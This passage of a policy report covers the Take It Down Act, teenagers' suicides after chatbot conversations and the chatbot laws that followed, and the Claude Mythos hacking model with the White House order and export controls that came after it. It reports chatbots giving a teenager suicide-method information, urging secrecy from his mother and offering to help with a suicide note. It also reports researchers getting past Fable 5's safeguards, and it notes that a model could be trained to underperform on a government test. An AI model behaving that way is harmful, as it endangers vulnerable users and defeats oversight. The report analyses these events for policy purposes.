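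NCOSE reports the first seizures of website domains under the Act. Police have arrested people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them, according to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn on the news site Techdirt. Victims have sued xAI, and xAI has sued one of its users. In September the FTC was still explaining how to report a platform (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), and as of early December it does not appear to have taken any platform to court under the Act.

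A few months is a short time to build such a case, and companies may have improved their procedures to avoid one. But the number of letters and arrests is weak evidence of how people fared when they asked for an image to be taken down. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they meet within 48 hours, or how many lawful images they remove by mistake, so both its supporters and its critics may lack the figures to settle their argument.

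## Teenagers' deaths and chatbot laws

Juliana Peralta, aged 13, Sewell Setzer III, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide between November 2023 and April 2025, each after months of conversation with AI chatbots. Their parents sued the companies behind the chatbots and asked legislators for new rules. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts eleven states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026.

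Few people outside the families knew of the deaths at the time, so the deaths themselves were not focusing events in Birkland's sense. Sewell's death became national news eight months later, when his mother sued in October 2024. Adam's parents sued in August 2025, four months after he died, and Juliana's sued in September 2025, nearly two years after her death. Because the lawsuits drew the attention, the families' lawyers could choose the date and give the public its first account of what had gone wrong.

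### What the chat records show

Juliana lived in Colorado and used Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025) draws on more than 300 pages of her conversations with a character called Hero, in which she said 55 times that she felt suicidal. In the logs, other chatbots also introduced sexual content that she had not invited, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). Her parents' lawsuit alleges that the company designed its chatbots to make children dependent and that the chatbots offered her no help, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which represents the family.

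Sewell, who lived in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, some of which engaged in romantic and sexual role play with him. When he mentioned suicide, one character told him not to talk like that and said it would not let him hurt himself, according to messages reproduced in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025). But it stayed in character. In their last conversation, in February 2024, he wrote about coming home to it, and it encouraged him to come. This exchange does not mention death, so the claim that the character encouraged suicide depends on what he had told it earlier.

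In his case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida described other difficulties in his life. A therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing about the app, and his parents had taken away his phone five days before he died. The judge assumed the family's account was true only to decide whether the case could proceed.

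Adam, a Californian, started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, written by his family's lawyers at Edelson PC, quotes conversations in which ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, advised him not to confide in his mother and offered to help with a suicide note. OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he get help, but then continued the conversation.

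OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. It denied that ChatGPT caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' descriptions of the logs can be true, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and also give dangerous answers, but the two sides disagree about what caused his death. The complaint says that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 in April, after OpenAI loosened its instructions on self-harm. The looser instructions may have led him to use ChatGPT more, but he may also have turned to it more as his condition worsened.

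### Research on chatbots and self-harm

Suicide usually has several causes, and a chat log cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Studies of larger groups could help, but so far they have mostly measured what chatbots write or how attached people become to them.

Two researchers from the non-profit Parents Together spent 50 hours on Character.AI posing as children and told CBS that they had recorded more than 600 harmful responses, about one every five minutes. One chatbot posing as a therapist explained how a child who had stopped taking antidepressants could hide it from a parent. The researchers were looking for harmful responses, so their count shows that these were easy to get but doesn't measure how often an ordinary child would see them.

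Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had first rated how dangerous an answer to each question could be. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the most dangerous questions, but were inconsistent on those rated in the middle. The study tested single questions, whereas Adam's conversations lasted for months. A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 adults for four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT most also reported more loneliness and dependence, though lonely people may use it more.

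Matthew Raine, Adam's father, told the Senate that by Sam Altman's estimate, 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves (Raine (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). Altman had multiplied about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide by the roughly 10 percent of people who use ChatGPT. The result would be the same whether ChatGPT caused suicides, prevented them or made no difference.

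In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million users at the time. With so many people in danger, even a small improvement in chatbots' responses could matter a great deal. None of this research shows whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate.

### How parents and their lawyers became policy entrepreneurs

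Megan Garcia, Sewell's mother and a lawyer, described her case as the first wrongful death lawsuit in the United States against an AI company over a suicide. On 16 September 2025, she and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), she asked Congress to preserve state product liability laws, prohibit romantic chatbot conversations with children, and require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols. She also wanted parents to have access to their children's data, because Character.AI had withheld her son's last messages as trade secrets.

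Raine asked only that OpenAI guarantee ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model his son had used. He and his wife had set up a foundation in Adam's name. Juliana's mother, Cynthia Montoya, approached legislators in Colorado about a bill to protect minors. All three parents fit the definition of a policy entrepreneur, though Garcia had the most detailed list of remedies.

Some of the remedies existed before the deaths. Matthew Bergman, who had previously represented people made ill by asbestos, founded the Social Media Victims Law Center in 2021 to bring product liability claims against technology companies. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective design. Bergman was already using this law against social media companies when he applied it to chatbots. The center represents Sewell's parents together with another legal group, Tech Justice Law, and it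 filed Juliana's case and two others on the day of the Senate hearing. In Garcia's case, Character.AI argued that its app was not a product under this law and that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech.

Age checks also came from the campaign over social media. A 2024 California law restricted "addictive feeds" for minors and will require companies to estimate users' ages from 2027. Legislators copied its approach for chatbots. The crisis protocol is the remedy most clearly connected to the deaths, although search engines had shown suicide hotline numbers for years. The protocol was easy for companies to accept.

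### What California's SB 243 requires

State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and ten weeks before Adam died. The draft analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* already included a crisis protocol, so the idea predated the Raines' lawsuit that August, though the lawsuit added urgency. Padilla told Tech Policy Press, in *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, that the issue hit especially close to home after Adam's death. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025.

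The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants.

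Three of its duties protect users of any age. A company must say that its chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

Other duties apply only when the company "knows" that a user is a minor. It must tell the user that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

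From July 2027, companies must report their protocols and number of crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law leaves other legal claims intact, so a family can still bring a product liability case.

Earlier drafts were stricter. One would have prohibited companies from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging them to use the chatbot more, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Legislators removed those bans and replaced outside audits with companies' own reports, and some supporters withdrew. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the final law "basically a Nothing Burger" in Newsday, while OpenAI praised it. Most of the remaining rules require notices, referrals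 and reports, rather than changes to how companies keep people talking.

### Why Newsom vetoed AB 1064

Common Sense Media sponsored a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also a Democrat. As introduced in February 2025, it covered AI and children more generally. It would have banned some facial recognition and "social scoring" as well as emotionally manipulative chatbots, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). By September legislators had narrowed it to companion chatbots, the issue the lawsuits had made urgent.

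The final version would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating; offering unsupervised therapy; engaging in sexual conversations; and putting agreement with the child ahead of facts or safety. From 2027, companies would have had to treat a user as a child unless they reasonably determined otherwise.

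Technology companies' trade groups asked for a veto in CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), arguing that the bill's definitions were vague and its standards for what a company should know were unreasonable. They had also argued that an ordinary answer about losing weight could encourage an eating disorder that the chatbot had no information about. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243, saying that it might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. Common Sense Media blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

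Lobbying may well have influenced Newsom, but the objection had merit. If children sent a chatbot ten million messages a day and one in every million replies was dangerous, it would give ten dangerous replies a day. Read literally, the "not foreseeably capable" standard would leave a company little choice but to exclude children. A duty to test for these behaviours and reduce them as far as reasonably possible would have kept most of the bill's value without requiring perfection.

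### The case for and against age checks and bans

Supporters of a ban can point to how many teenagers use these products. Common Sense Media told California's legislature that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions and that about a third of users reported negative experiences, such as discomfort with what the chatbot did. Parents can't easily supervise this use. Juliana's parents monitored her phone but had never heard of Character.AI.

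Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended chat for under-18s. The Kentucky Attorney General, who later sued the company, pointed out that minors could still use other features, including one for creating romantic stories between characters. CBS reporters found in December that they could reach the adult version by lying about their age. When they wrote that they wanted to die, the app displayed a link to mental health resources, which they could close and keep chatting.

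A more reliable check would require an identity document, a face scan or close analysis of behaviour, and adults would have to go through it too. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, says that nobody can verify a minor's age "without being privacy invasive". The industry has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is fair, because people tell chatbots things they would not want linked to their passport. A company could reduce the risk by having a separate service confirm only that someone is over 18 and then delete the evidence.

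The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in June 2025. Chatbots are a harder case because minors also use them for homework, and Newsom argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely.

Suddenly losing access to a chatbot can also be dangerous for a child who has become attached to it. The Social Media Victims Law Center describes a New York girl who attempted suicide after her mother blocked Character.AI. She recovered and no longer uses the app. Her case is a reason to combine a ban with gradual withdrawal and support from people, though it doesn't show that children should keep using the app.

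### Google and the state bills of 2026

Early in 2026, Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Washington's governor, for example, proposed referrals to services such as the national 988 suicide and crisis line and a ban on manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot. Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026) connected the proposal to the families' lawsuits.

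California's SB 243 became the main model for state chatbot bills. In September, under a headline that named Google as a drafter, NPR reported that companies had contributed heavily to many of the bills and that some of the resulting laws exempted most of the popular chatbots.

In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska closely resembled a new Oregon law but contained similar concessions to industry. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could free companies such as Google and Meta from the rules. All six limited lawsuits by victims, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. The bills also narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a minor. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", while Arizona's extra protections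 applied only to an "account holder who is a minor".

Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its part in drafting the bills or about the exemptions. Bagchi said he had seen no model bill and that Google had simply been "consistent on what they want to see" when legislators consulted it.

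Four of the six states had passed chatbot laws by June, but similar bills can change a good deal before they pass, so some exemptions may not have survived. Supplying a draft is also normal lobbying. Public Citizen supplied one on election deepfakes, and in January a coalition of consumer groups published its own draft, EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), which treats chatbots as products.

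The exemption for embedded chatbots is reasonable for a shop's assistant that only answers questions about deliveries. It makes much less sense for a general chatbot inside a search engine or messaging app, where a teenager can confide in it as easily as in a separate app. Legislators could instead base the exemption on what a chatbot can discuss, as SB 243 does for video games, regardless of where a company puts it.

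### Would these laws have helped Sewell and Adam?

The table shows how SB 243, AB 1064 and Arizona's bill (as Transformer described it) would have applied to the two cases if each measure had been in force.

| Question | SB 243 | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Arizona's Google-backed bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it cover Character.AI? | Yes | Yes | Probably, as a separate app |
| Would it cover ChatGPT? | Probably, since Adam used it as a confidant | Yes, according to the legislature's analysis | Probably, as a separate app |
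| When would the rules for minors apply? | When the company knew the user's age | When it knew; from 2027, unless it reasonably judged the user an adult | When the account holder was a minor |
| What was the most relevant duty? | Crisis protocol and referrals | Keeping an unsafe chatbot away from minors | Preventing responses that prompt suicidal thoughts |

SB 243's crisis protocol would have applied when Sewell wrote openly about suicide. A referral might have helped, because his mother says the chatbot never told him to talk to a human. But software that looks for explicit statements could easily have missed his last messages about coming home. The rules for minors would have depended on whether Character.AI knew his age. Even then, SB 243 doesn't prohibit romantic role play, which Garcia considered central to the harm.

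In Adam's case, ChatGPT had already done much of what SB 243 requires. By OpenAI's count, it referred him to help more than 100 times. Under the law, those referrals would appear in an annual report as evidence that the protocol was working. The duty to prevent suicide content is more relevant, because ChatGPT gave him information about methods. But SB 243 requires a company to maintain a protocol and publish its details, and a court would have to decide how well the protocol must work.

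According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age as 16, so his family could argue that OpenAI knew he was a minor. He would then have been due a reminder every three hours. By March he was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day, so he would have received at most one a day.

AB 1064 would have gone further. If the companies had identified both boys as minors and could not make these chatbots safe enough, the bill would have kept the boys from using them. It would also have cut off millions of teenagers who use ChatGPT for schoolwork.

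The exemptions in Arizona's bill would have made little difference in these cases, because both boys used standalone apps and had paid subscriptions. The limits on lawsuits would have mattered more to their parents. But NPR's account suggests that some states' laws may exempt ChatGPT altogether, and the duties in such a law would not have helped Adam.

None of the three measures clearly requires a company to involve another person when a child is in danger. Adam's parents didn't know that he was suicidal, while OpenAI's software was flagging more than 20 of his messages a week. An alert to his parents, or a trained reviewer who read the flagged messages, would have made another person aware of the danger. OpenAI introduced parental alerts in September 2025 for teenagers' accounts linked to a parent's. But alerts would lead some children to stop confiding in anyone, and some parents would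 make things worse, so a reviewer should be able to contact a crisis service instead.

### Proposals in Congress and Florida

Several federal bills followed the September 2025 hearing. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal then introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. Both remedies were similar to ones Garcia had requested. The Take It Down Act covers intimate images but not conversations, and NPR reported in September 2026 that there was still no federal law governing AI systems.

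In July 2026 Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and Jon Husted, a Republican, introduced the CHAT Act 2.0. Besides age checks and usage limits, it would require companies to notify parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Of the proposals described here, this one fits Adam's case best. But it would also prohibit AI from giving minors crisis counselling, so companies would need to know what a chatbot may still write to a child in crisis before a person responds.

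Representative Becca Balint, a Vermont Democrat, took a different approach that month with the Addictive Design Act. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) reports that it would keep minors away from chatbots with features such as typing bubbles, avatars, conversations longer than two hours and memory of personal information. This revives the concern with engagement that California removed from SB 243. The rule on memory could backfire, because a chatbot that remembers last week's explicit message can better recognise a vague one today. The bill would also spend $3 million on research and require companies to give the researchers data, which could help answer the question of cause.

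Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was already investigating an OpenAI chatbot when he said in September that he would seek new penalties for chatbot companies that abet crimes (Rohrer 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). Florida already treats deliberately assisting a suicide as manslaughter, but it would be difficult to prove that a company did so deliberately when its software wrote the messages and no employee read them. A penalty for ignoring known dangers would be more useful in cases like Sewell's.

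### The settlements with Character.AI and Google

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, including those over Sewell and Juliana. Google was a defendant because it had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. They had left Google after it refused, on safety grounds, to release an earlier chatbot they had built. Google says Character.AI designed and managed its own models. The settlements ended these cases before a jury could decide whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. The Raines' case against OpenAI continued, and by September NPR had counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots.

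Lawsuits seem to have changed Character.AI's conduct faster than legislation did. The company announced its restrictions on minors two months before SB 243 took effect, while several families' lawsuits against it were pending. Kentucky later became the first state to sue the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

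## Claude Mythos and the White House order on frontier AI

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Eight weeks later President Trump, who had revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, signed an order asking developers to show such models to the government before release. The focusing event for the order was Anthropic's warning about its own model, not a cyberattack.

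### What Mythos could do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos found thousands of software flaws in a few weeks that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and said it did not plan a general release.

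On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to make sure they were protecting their systems, as Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported. Banks share operating systems and other software, so one flaw could expose many of them at once, and customers who lose confidence in a bank can drain its deposits within days. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, played down the meeting's urgency, saying the bankers were already in town for other meetings, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

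The announcement met most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, and it pointed to a serious future harm, with banks among the likely victims. But officials learned of it before the public did, because Anthropic had been briefing them. The company also chose the date and at first supplied nearly all the evidence.

Independent evidence soon came from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos could break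 into a well-defended one. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that in later tests both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded the institute's forecast of how fast such abilities would grow.

### Four remedies and their earlier versions

In early May Hassett suggested the strictest remedy, requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, "just like an FDA [Food and Drug Administration] drug". By that evening the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had backed away from the idea and promised to empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy", according to Bailey (2026) in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*. Gary Marcus had already made the comparison with medicines to the Senate in May 2023, at the hearing where Sam Altman asked for licences.

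Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote to Trump five days after Hassett's remark with a more detailed plan. The government would review developers that had spent $100 million on computing for frontier models in the past year, or that earned $500 million a year from AI. It would check whether their models could help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as well as hacking. Developers would have to pass to win federal contracts, and Congress would later add civil penalties. The group cited its July 2025 list of priorities, published nine months before the Mythos announcement, as evidence that it had long supported testing.

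Some of Trump's allies wanted mandatory approval too. Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, and more than 60 others signed a letter organised by the group Humans First, arguing that no company should have unchecked power to release untested systems on the public, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Their distrust of Silicon Valley made them unusual partners for AI safety groups.

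A second remedy was to strengthen CAISI, the government's testing body. In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino asked Congress to establish CAISI in law and give it at least $84 million a year. Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also wanted a stronger CAISI, and closer but light-touch coordination between companies and officials. Bailey rejected the comparison with the FDA because a drug is a stable product, whereas an AI model may behave differently in use than in tests. Bailey acknowledged that many of these ideas were already taking shape under the Biden order that Trump revoked.

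The third remedy, voluntary coordination, was already in use. Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years, and in May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had proposed giving officials time to "kick the tires" of a new model before its release.

Supporters of the fourth remedy thought governments were paying too much attention to who could use the models. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argued for spending more on repairing software and for keeping advanced AI widely available, so that a few companies and agencies would not control it. Models that anyone can download were only six to nine months behind the best closed ones, by one researcher's estimate, so restrictions could not delay access for long. This remedy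 also had an earlier version, since the administration had endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. But the researcher's estimate also supports a temporary restriction, because defenders could repair much software in six months. The Stimson Center accepted that limiting Mythos at first may have been right.

### The cancelled signing

The draft order that leaked in May was much milder than Hassett's suggestion. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. The draft also ruled out using the order to create a mandatory licence.

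The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, telephoned the president that morning without telling other officials. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement and let China take the lead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). A source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted", a dismissive term for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. PYMNTS reported that Musk denied pressing the administration to drop the order. Trump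 told reporters that he had postponed it because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

The industry was divided. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for voluntary vetting. It changed little for them because they already let CAISI test their models. A 90-day wait would still have been a real burden on any developer that took part. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute noted that companies had recently released six models in three months, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the staff to review so many at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein nonetheless thought vetting was worth these drawbacks. They warned that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise one under pressure after the next scare, which would be "a recipe for overreach".

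### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the order twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the maximum period of early access had fallen from 90 days to 30, and Sacks dropped his opposition after that change. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found the earlier and signed versions otherwise largely similar.

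Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is one of them and, if so, offer the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days therefore end when selected companies receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

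The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials can coordinate finding flaws and distributing repairs. Agencies must improve their own defences and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools. The order keeps the clause against mandatory licensing.

Scientific American called the order a fundamental shift from the administration's hands-off approach, while the CSIS analysts thought Mythos had barely changed it. Both are partly right. Officials who had removed Biden's reporting rule now wanted to inspect models before release, and even Sacks conceded that the cyber risks were "more on the real side". This is fairly good evidence that Mythos changed minds about the danger, though it persuaded fewer people that companies should be forced to comply. The final text was close to what the leading companies were already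 doing.

Advocates of stronger rules treated the order as a first step. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had said in May that "voluntary commitments will not cut it", but he welcomed the order and called the White House "Mythos-pilled", according to Rocco's *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances*. He then asked Congress to make the order's protections mandatory. The same week, OpenAI proposed a compromise that would make federal testing compulsory but not let officials block a release, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026).

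### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer Mythos model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

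The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's launch partners, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the method revealed only minor, known flaws, which competing models could find without any bypass. The company argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic later ran tests in which even its small, cheap Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one attack the Amazon researchers had obtained.

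The government never published its directive, so outsiders can't compare its reasons with Anthropic's. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Officials had often used this power to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. The article also reported speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that label unconstitutional.

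Political hostility may have played a part, but it does not explain everything, because the government also held back OpenAI's latest model over similar risks. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) treats both cases as a warning about improvised licensing, in which the standards are unknown and the legal authority is disputed. It adds that a company might hesitate to report a danger if the likely response is a ban.

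Anthropic retrained one of its filters, which then blocked the Amazon method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick reports of serious safeguard failures, and computing capacity for official tests.

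These were much stronger commitments than the June order asked for, and Anthropic made them after the controls forced it to switch off its two newest models. The controls fit the danger poorly because they removed a tool that defenders were using while leaving other models with the same abilities available. The agencies also had not yet built the testing process that the order gave them 60 days to design. An emergency power to stop a release is sensible for a model that gives attackers new abilities, provided the government explains the danger and the company can challenge the evidence.

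### Did Anthropic use fear to win favourable rules?

Sacks had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported exempting smaller developers from California's SB 53. The suspicion had a precedent in February 2019, when OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. OpenAI released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

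A warning can be both sincere and profitable. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both benefited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which served the Baptists' moral aims and closed the bootleggers' legal competitors. Evidence that Anthropic gained from its warning would therefore not show that the warning was false.

Anthropic did gain influence. By its own account, it worked closely with the government for the ten weeks before 30 June as officials developed the order's approach, so this work began about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google later commented on a draft of the voluntary framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that large companies agreed to the final version at the White House on 4 August, but that the administration did not plan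 to publish it. Smaller laboratories therefore could not read the standards their own models might have to meet. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to release the framework, warning that secrecy could entrench the largest companies. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually opposes regulation. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some details. Withholding the hacking test would be reasonable, since a developer could train a model to do badly on it, but that reason does not justify hiding who must be tested or how officials choose trusted partners.

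Critics could also point to the timing of Fable's release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months before it began selling a public version. Anthropic replies that it said from the start that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards, and that it doubled its safeguards staff in the month before Fable's launch. Restricting Mythos may also have cost less in lost sales than it appears, because officials cited a shortage of computing capacity as one reason for delaying wider access.

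The evidence against deliberate exaggeration is stronger. The British tests confirmed a real advance, and OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities. Mozilla reported that its Firefox team, using Mythos, had fixed more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) appeared on the day of the announcement. Willison had earlier mocked Microsoft's release of the Bing chatbot, so he was not inclined to accept companies' judgement about their own products.

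Anthropic also did not get the rules it wanted. It had called for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases by any leading developer, through a transparent process. The order binds none of its competitors, and a ban on Anthropic's own models followed. A company that had captured its regulator would have done better. The complaint about privileged access is sounder, but the White House decided to keep the framework secret, and OpenAI and Google benefited as much as Anthropic did. The Stimson Center criticised the restrictions on Mythos but also thought malice unlikely. It worried that a less scrupulous company could use the same argument later, when officials might have become used to accepting it.

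### What the order would do about software flaws

Programmers had introduced the flaws that Mythos found, in some cases decades earlier, and the danger is that attackers will find them before someone repairs them. The order could help at several points between the discovery of a flaw and its repair.

| Step | What the order offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A company develops a model that is good at hacking | Up to 30 days of government access | The company can refuse |
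| Defenders search for flaws | Early access for trusted partners | Other organisations must wait |
| Programmers write repairs | A clearinghouse to set priorities | It guarantees no new money for the work |
| Organisations install the repairs | Binding directives for civilian federal agencies | Hospitals and banks need not follow them |
| Attackers obtain a similar model | Priority for prosecuting AI-assisted hacking | Many attackers are abroad |

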